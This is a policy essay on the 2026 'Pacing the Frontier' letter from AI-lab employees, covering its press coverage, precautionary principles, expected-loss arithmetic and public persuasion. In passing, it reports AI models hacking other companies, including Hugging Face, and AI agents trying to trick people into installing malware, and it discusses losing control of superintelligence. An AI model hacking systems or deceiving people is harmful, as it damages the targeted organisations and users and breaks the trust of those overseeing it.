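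According to the paper, almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some doubted that a pause was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe anybody who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text.

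Others liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be particularly wise to step back and let everyone breathe. But nobody the students interviewed was confident a pause would happen.

They had signed mainly to get attention. Some hoped to give AI companies an excuse to be careful, and Reiner thought the letter had done so. Others wanted to wake up regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Many wanted the public to notice the risks. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, and that he had signed because on average he shared its sentiment.

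Their fears varied just as much. Nearly all of them worried that companies were releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood. Most mentioned lost jobs, and others brought up propaganda, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and the power of a few large companies. Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to human survival. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, thought that systems more powerful than GPT-4 weren't safe to develop. Perilli didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, but both signatures counted equally towards a demand that it stop.

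The signers did all agree that companies were developing AI too fast and that its development should not be left entirely to the free market.

The study is weak evidence about the other signers, more than 50,000 by the students' count. The paper was not peer reviewed, about three-quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute, and the method favoured people connected to MIT. Signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who fully agreed. Most of the replies also came in April and May, after the letter had attracted heavy criticism, so some people may have been distancing themselves from it. Misquotation is unlikely, though, because the interviewees approved how the paper presented them. A sample of 37 volunteers is not enough to calculate what share of the signers privately rejected the pause. But several well-informed people clearly signed without wanting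 or expecting one, so it is unsafe to assume that everyone who signed supported a pause.

### The wording of "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a much narrower request. It begins with the hope that AI could create a far better future, then raises the possibility that AI companies are close to automating AI research. The signers see "a real risk" that AI will then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. Society "may need the option to buy time", they write, but companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

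The signers don't give examples of such tools. A technical tool might be a way to check how much computing power a rival is using, and a governance tool might be a treaty with inspectors. As a draft mandate, the request has an actor (the US government) and an action (support the effort), but no budget or date. It also has no rule for when to use the tools, so people who disagree about that could still sign.

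The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a page named after the letter, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Signers could add public comments, and 70 did, so some of their reservations are unusually easy to find:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race if they want to survive.
- David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
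- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think that the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace, or the only one.

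If a bill to slow down AI came to a vote next month, Gao and Sawyer would probably vote differently. Both could still sign the statement honestly, because building a way to slow AI down and using it are separate decisions. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, made this point in her comment and added that it may never be necessary to use it. Some signers had no reservations. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) explained that he had signed simply because he agreed with the statement.

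In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter's narrow wording as a deliberate choice. The drafters asked for groundwork and left the decision to intervene for later. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and they didn't spell out the threat to human survival. This allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or had different views of the danger. Mowshowitz would have gone further, but he thinks the drafters got about as strong a text as they could without losing important signatories.

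According to Axios (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had also helped shape the petition's language.

Nate Soares of MIRI was less impressed, and criticized the letter clause by clause in a piece that Mowshowitz reprints. He thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. Readers would think of AI models that hack other companies, as OpenAI's had just done to Hugging Face, while signers could mean machines that replace humanity. He also disliked the mild opening about a better future that "is not guaranteed", and imagined engineers describing a bridge that way while they argued over whether it would collapse. He proposed saying that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence and agreed that the drafters had been ambiguous on purpose, but he thought the word "stop" would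 have lost them many signatures.

Their disagreement is about the purpose of the letter. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a rival company, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. Employees of competing companies may each want a slowdown but assume that their rivals don't, in which case nobody proposes one. A short text corrects that assumption because hundreds of them can sign it, whereas hardly anyone would agree with all of a long text that included every condition. For this purpose the ambiguity does little harm. But a legislator trying to judge the danger can't tell from the text whether a signer fears a few hacked servers or human extinction, and on that point Soares has the better argument.

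The number of signers is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of first-day signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, or about 4% of the three together. The Google figure is probably too high, because the signers came from across Google, including its cloud business, but the calculation used only 10,219 employees, a small part of its staff. The other 96% may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign it, or never seen it. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger share of the best-known people signed, so the low percentage doesn't mean the letter is a fringe view.

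Famous signers can also make a letter look like company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this one. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that talk at rival companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Four days earlier, a separate letter had appeared defending open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies behind it, and OpenAI later joined them. It is consistent to support both letters, but someone who knew of only one would get a rather different idea of what OpenAI wanted from the government.

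### What the headlines kept

Reporters had a short text in plain English that did not ask for a slowdown now. Gold (2026) still opens her CNN article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, with staff urging the government to slow the pace of AI. Her second sentence correctly describes the request as support for tools.

Other outlets made the same change. In the Euronews (2026) headline, employees petition the government to "facilitate industry slowdown". The OECD's AI incident monitor titles its entry *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), though the entry's AI-generated summary is more accurate. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* includes the words "if necessary" only below the headline. As in health news, readers who stop at the headline are the most likely to miss the condition.

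Reporters needed only a few words to distinguish a request for tools to slow AI down from a request for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) opened *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, in Fortune, by writing that the signers wanted tools to slow down AI "if it ever becomes necessary". She also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause". Bloomberg's Metz and Ghaffary included "if needed" in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The distinction also fit in headlines, such as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Another, from NBC News and listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, described scientists asking for "tools to pace AI development".

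The condition could also disappear within a single outlet's coverage. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a request for an international framework "capable of throttling" AI development. Six days later, another Axios story described the same petition as calling for a global effort to slow AI development. Without "capable of", a request for the ability to slow development became a request to slow it.

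An article in The Next Web contradicted itself. It says near the top that the letter "is not a call to stop" and doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. But it ends with Gao's comment that people must coordinate to slow down the race, and presents this as the letter's central solution. Gao did write that, but Gao was one signer among several, including Sawyer and Hadfield. The comment was probably the most tempting to quote because it was the most dramatic, but presenting it this way replaced a demand that everyone had signed with one signer's opinion.

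*AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, introduced a different error. It reported that the employees asked the government to help slow the *release* of the most advanced models. But a company can use an unreleased model to do AI research, which is what worried the signers. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment that rules for public models alone might slow access without slowing the frontier. A legislator who relied on the article could therefore write a law that did not address the main danger.

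"Slowdown" was a reasonable word for the headline writers to choose. Nobody needs special tools to speed AI up, and Anthropic's statement of support mentioned "the ability to slow it". Altman, who didn't sign, also said in an interview published that day that the industry might have to pace itself. But the headlines omitted that any slowdown was conditional. This matters to a government because it could meet the actual request with a research budget and some diplomacy, while a slowdown would mean restricting some of the most valuable companies in the world.

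### From signatures to a tally

The day after the letter appeared, a supporter posted advice for Americans who wanted to write to Congress about it. They could ask for a halt to AI development, a slowdown, or preparations for one later. The supporter told them not to worry much about the exact framing, since there was no particular bill to support or oppose. A staffer would probably glance at each message and add a mark to a spreadsheet under a heading like "AI regulation good".

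This is one person's understanding of how congressional offices work, and it may be wrong. If it is right, offices count a voter who wants a permanent ban and a voter who wants a feasibility study the same way. The tally would still show a politician whether voters care about AI. But it would be little help in choosing between two bills, and a politician who already favours either one could cite the same total in its support.

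The supporter also provided a model email, which accurately describes the letter as a call for the government to prepare to slow AI down. The sender then asks the representative to support an international agreement that will end the race. Anyone who copied the email would be using the signatories' authority to ask for a treaty, although the signatories had asked for tools to slow AI down.

Politicians can also attach their own proposals to a letter. Representative Ted Lieu tied the letter to a bill for an AI kill switch, according to The Next Web. In September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published their own demand, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all the leading AI companies to "immediately" establish a "Mutually Agreed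 Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They wrote about initiatives to "pace the frontier", much as the employees had, but didn't mention the July letter, so they may not have based their demand on it.

The employees had asked a government to help develop tools that society might need. The legislators wanted the companies themselves to start at once, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Bores and colleagues may have left out the "if" deliberately, because they thought the time to slow down had come. They cited recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these a warning shot.

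## How precaution turns a possibility into a duty to act

The employees who asked for tools to slow AI down and the state legislators who demanded an immediate pacing framework may well have agreed about the danger. People who accept that a harm may happen can still disagree about what to do, because the decision to act doesn't follow from the factual claim alone. A government also needs a rule for how much harm, and how much evidence of it, justifies each measure.

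Diplomats and environmental lawyers mostly use some version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. Economists prefer to multiply a loss by its probability and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Both approaches are hard to apply when the loss is human extinction.

### Weak and strong precaution

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined the many versions of the precautionary principle and found the same three parts in all of them: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. People can fill in these parts very differently:

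| Version | Kind of harm | Level of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full scientific certainty | States don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not yet established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity |
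| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible damage to nature | Effects not fully understood | The activity does not go ahead |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the Rio and Wingspread texts as standard examples. Principle 15, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro, is weaker. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a minister can still reject a measure because it costs too much or the threat isn't serious. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at a conference, is stronger because it calls for precautions and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

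The 2025 statement on superintelligence takes the strong form of precaution, because a lack of scientific consensus is enough to keep its ban in place. *Pacing the Frontier* is much closer to Principle 15, because its signers don't treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason to delay preparing for it.

None of the three versions in the table includes a minimum probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the version of the philosopher David Resnik, who asks only for "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious". Resnik counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy or a precedent. People may find a threat plausible even if they think it will almost certainly never happen.

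### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. It requires precautions against anything that might cause harm, even without proof. But both taking a precaution and leaving things alone might cause harm, so a government that applied the rule consistently could neither allow an activity nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the rule only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

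I. J. Good's 1965 paper is an example. Under the strong version, his clause about docility would be a reason not to build the machine, and his opening sentence would be a reason to build it quickly. Both would count as reasons even though Good had proved neither claim, because the strong version doesn't require proof.

Regulators face milder forms of this problem all the time. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes an American dispute in the late 1970s over nitrites in bacon. Nitrites stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, but scientists had found that they can also form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, and inaction would have left the risk of cancer. The Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which keeps the carcinogens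 from forming. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens.

Allowing a little nitrite in bacon doesn't answer Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle, because a rule that any threat can trigger would forbid that too. The regulators were comparing risks, and the strong version provides no method for doing so. His objection mostly doesn't apply to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures, since a measure that does more harm than good is hardly cost-effective. Sunstein also accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

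### When to plan for the worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, proposed a precautionary principle in 2006. It uses a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin would be absurd as a rule for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better. It would do so even if good circumstances had a 99% chance, when the first option would yield 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

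Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
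4. The outcomes are realistic enough to count as credible threats.

AI meets the first condition fairly easily. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), estimates of the chance of doom range from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But someone who appeals to Gardiner's rule can't also present a 10% risk as a measurement, because maximin is meant for people without usable probabilities.

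It is much less clear that people care little about the gains. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of superintelligence, which might matter a great deal to someone with an incurable disease. A supporter of the rule could reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, as the economist Jonathan Aldred argues in general terms. The condition is also easier to meet when the restriction is narrow. Unlike a ban on all advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence would leave people with the benefits of ordinary AI.

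Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but for the third condition to be of any use the cautious option must guarantee something better. A ban in one country may not, if a rival builds the machine anyway. An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the encyclopedia also covers, shows how much this matters. A lake seems to be dying, and people can treat it with a chemical that will harm the animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work:

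| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of treatment is both a dead lake and sick animals. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. It favours treatment, because treatment can turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 points worse than treatment.

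In the AI version of the lake example, humanity takes the place of the lake and a costly ban on superintelligence takes the place of the treatment. If the ban might fail, its worst case is extinction plus the cost of the ban, which is worse than extinction alone, so maximin recommends against it. People who think worst-case reasoning naturally favours restraint have usually assumed that restraint works.

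The fourth condition causes the most argument. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. But Gardiner asks whether a threat is credible, and it can be credible before anyone has built the system that would pose it. The intelligence-explosion paper by Hinton, Bengio and others offers a mechanism and some evidence for very rapid progress, enough to make such progress plausible in Resnik's sense. Extinction would take several further steps, which the paper's estimates don't cover.

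Gardiner's rule thus gives some support to a narrow restriction on superintelligence that other countries would also obey. It gives almost none to a general slowdown, which would give up more, possibly for a weaker guarantee.

### The expected-loss calculation

People who are willing to use probabilities can do without a special rule for catastrophes. A measure is worth its cost if

p × e × L > C

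Here p is the probability of the harm without the measure, e is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the measure. For a conditional warning, p has two factors:

p = P(condition) × P(harm given the condition)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies build superintelligence without a reliable way to control it, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. If extinction can't happen any other way, its probability, p, is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Someone who repeats only the "10% chance" makes the risk look twice as large as it is. The error grows as the condition becomes less likely, so if the condition had a 5% chance, leaving it out would make the risk look 20 times as large.

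Real warnings can have more factors. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make its goals match human ones. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Estimating this risk requires three probabilities: that people build such a machine, that they then lose control, and that most people die as a result. Christiano didn't give a number for any of them.

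Keeping the factors separate also helps in choosing a measure. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) splits the case for extinction into two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will destroy humanity if it does. Humanity survives if either premise is false. A ban is meant to make the first less likely to hold, as research on controlling AI is for the second. With the invented numbers above, halving either factor cuts p from 0.05 to 0.025, but someone who remembers only "a 10% chance of extinction" can't see that there are two ways to lower the risk.

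Dropping the condition can change a decision about an ordinary disaster, but it rarely changes one about extinction. The table compares a cyberattack that would cost $1 trillion with the deaths of 8 billion people, valued at $1 million each, far below the figure American regulators use. All the figures are illustrative.

| | p | e | L | p × e × L | C | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, with the condition | 0.05 | 20% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $15 billion | No |
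| Cyberattack, without it | 0.10 | 20% | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Extinction, with the condition | 0.05 | 1% | $8,000 trillion | $4 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |
| Extinction, without it | 0.10 | 1% | $8,000 trillion | $8 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

A measure that removes only 1% of the extinction risk is worth $4 trillion, so it would still be worth taking at a cost of $100 billion, or even $1 trillion. As Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts it, almost any cost "becomes tolerable" when weighed against extinction.

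But e can be negative. If a measure removes 1% of the risk in one way and adds 2% in another, it raises the risk by 1% overall, which at the same value of L does $4 trillion of damage. A slowdown might add to the risk by letting less careful developers take the lead, and money for safety research might add to it by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. When L is large enough to make the budget trivial, even a small increase in risk does enormous damage. Someone who wants to use the threat of extinction to justify a law therefore has to show that the law would reduce the risk overall, and a high estimate of p doesn't show that.

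People who count future generations arrive at a much larger L. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and points out that exposure could include every human life until the sun burns out. With a large enough L, any p above zero is decisive. The same reasoning would be just as decisive for someone who claimed, like Good, that humanity will die out unless it builds the machine soon. It therefore supports opposite policies, which is roughly Sunstein's point.

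Published estimates of extinction risk also don't quite match the p in the formula, which is the probability if the government does not adopt the measure. Forecasters may have assumed that governments will act. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania warned that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for a ban or heavy regulation. Using such a forecast to argue against regulation would be like cancelling a vaccination programme because a forecast that assumes vaccination predicts little illness.

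People can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such natural baseline. Companies already work on making their systems do what customers want, so nobody expects a world with "no safety measures".

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to regulate many risks that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner looked for such false alarms in a review published in a European Environment Agency report. The review builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*.

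The study drew 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews with experts in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. It then checked each one against reviews by scientific bodies. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there.

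Only four passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The disease returned but did far less damage.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
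- American regulators held back the irradiation of food for about two decades over doubts about its safety for consumers.

In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, damaged spruce and fir at high altitude, though some critics had dismissed it as little threat to forests. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the remaining cases were alarms that never led to regulation, arguments that considered only one of several risks, or trade-offs such as the one over nitrites.

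Four out of 88 is under 5%, but this isn't the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the sample consists of cases somebody had already called false alarms. Most came from a handful of books and reports by four sets of authors. The sample leaves out regulations nobody complained about and false alarms nobody noticed because a ban ended the research. The strict definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low. Among the settled cases alone, four were false alarms and about 29 were real risks, so roughly one in eight was a false alarm.

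Warnings can do harm without becoming mandates, and leaving out alarms that did not lead to regulation hides that harm. The scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is not in the final four, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Many British parents still refused it.

The review is an even poorer guide to AI. All four false alarms concerned harms that scientists could study in animals, patients or fields, and people learned within a season or a few decades that the alarms were wrong. If no disaster followed a ban on superintelligence, that couldn't show the ban was unnecessary, so the ban could probably never count as a false alarm by this definition.

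The swine flu case shows that a measure can prove unnecessary without having been foolish. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. Officials had reason to worry, because every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines and said he would "gamble on the side of caution".

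The last flu pandemic, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 people in the country and cost it about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had worked perfectly, the money would have been well spent if the probability of a similar epidemic was above about 3.5%, without counting the deaths prevented or adjusting for inflation. If the vaccine had removed only half the risk, the threshold would have been about 7%. Given what officials knew in the spring, spending the money does not look reckless by either threshold.

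They handled the possible harms of vaccination less well. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, partly because injecting 200 million people with anything is risky. The official minutes suggest the committee never properly discussed this. There was a serious argument against waiting, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks. But by mid-December 1976, after some 40 million vaccinations, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme.

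### Whether to use a number at all

Unlike Ford's advisers, who could look at past epidemics, researchers have no past extinctions by AI to study, yet many publish a "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term became "suddenly mainstream" in the autumn of 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, his warning drew 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his time span correctly, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which would leave about four years.

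Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should ignore such numbers. They made the case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and republished it in September 2026 with "(still)" added to the title. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- Insurers use past observations. They can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but AI has never driven a species like ours to extinction.
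- Astronomers can also use theory. They can work out the risk from large asteroids by counting small ones and applying physics. No comparable theory covers how technology and politics will develop.
- Failing both, a forecaster can offer a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In 1942, scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to keep going. Homeland Security Newswire recommends the same discipline for AI. But the physicists could calculate an answer because they had a theory of the reaction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no such theory for AI risk.

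Personal judgments of the risk differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

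A forecaster's good record on other questions does not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters, like safety researchers, are often drawn to AI risk by their fears and so overestimate it.

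People also disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, adds that most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgical odds, come from an established method. People reasonably assume that an expert's 20% does too. A financial adviser who told a client the chance of ruin was 0.05% and later admitted to guessing would lose the client's trust, even if the guess was sincere.

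This is a strong case against treating P(doom) as a measurement. It is a weaker case against using probabilities in a decision, because a government that refuses to name one still has to decide. A legislator who accepts the other figures in the extinction example and still votes against the $100 billion measure is acting as though p were below 0.125%. (Someone who thinks the measure wouldn't work can vote no whatever p is, so a vote alone doesn't reveal the number.)

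The calculation is more useful when it runs from the decision back to the probability. A researcher commenting on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog recommends starting with decision thresholds, since P(doom) matters only in relation to particular choices. At a cost of $100 billion, the tournament's median estimates from experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) are both above the threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 1.25%, which is between the two medians, and legislators need to settle the dispute.

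Some measures may be worthwhile at any plausible estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they say policy should aim to reduce uncertainty and help society withstand shocks. Better defences against hacking would help whether the hackers were criminals or runaway AI agents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, also expects the necessary measures to be "less sweeping or novel" than either side supposes.

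The remaining disagreement is over restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions and claim that they would probably increase the risk of extinction. In the Knight essay, they argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands would create single points of failure and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. That is a claim about e, and it deserves as much scrutiny as any P(doom). Aryeh Englander, replying to the 2024 essay on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, asked how they could be so sure that restrictions would increase the risk if the future is as hard to predict as they say. He was happy with policies that help if the risk is low, but wanted those policies to help if it is high too.

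Narayanan and Kapoor deal with part of this in a footnote. They examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas the Wingspread statement puts it on the developer. With evidence this thin, whoever carries the burden will usually lose, so a legislature that adopts either rule has largely decided the question before it looks at any estimates.

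## Whether catastrophic framing persuades the public

Most voters will never compare estimates of p or argue about the burden of proof. A legislator who needs their support will still want to know whether a warning of extinction persuades them. "Persuade" can mean several things that campaigners and pollsters often mix up:

- believing the risk, such as giving a higher estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone
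- ranking it as a priority, above prices, jobs or war
- supporting a rule, such as a ban on superintelligence
- acting, by signing a petition, writing to a legislator or changing a vote

People can believe that a danger is real, treat it as a priority, or support a law to address it without doing the others. Someone may believe that an asteroid could destroy the town and still want the mayor to repair the roads first. Someone else may support a law on AI because they worry about deepfakes, while thinking that the idea of extinction is nonsense.

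### Fear and a workable remedy

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that frightens people in order to change their behaviour. Much of the research is about health topics such as smoking and vaccination, because health campaigns use fear appeals constantly.

The main theory is that people who learn about a danger ask whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, people who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they may try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling themselves that the danger is small.

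If this is right, a warning may also be less useful without its condition, because a phrase like Hinton's "unless we do something" at least suggests there is a remedy.

Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think these appeals work only in very rare cases, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them. The best evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants.

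On average, the fear appeals worked (d = 0.29). People who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations further in the intended direction than people who saw a milder one or none. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

The theory was only partly right. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out. But fear appeals without one did not backfire, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which any did. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

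They also found that messages stressing susceptibility (how likely the harm is to happen to the reader) changed intentions and behaviour. Messages that also stressed severity (how bad the harm is) changed attitudes as well. A warning that AI could cause human extinction is as severe as a warning can be. It includes the reader, but it seldom explains how or when the harm would reach them.

The average participant was under 23, and the recommended remedies were mostly things one person can do. Individuals cannot protect themselves from superintelligence on their own, so the remedy would have to be collective, such as a law. People would have to believe both that the law would work and that asking for it would make a difference.

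### Belief in the risk

Headlines about extinction make people take the risk slightly more seriously. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses and collected the data between February and June 2024.

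Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

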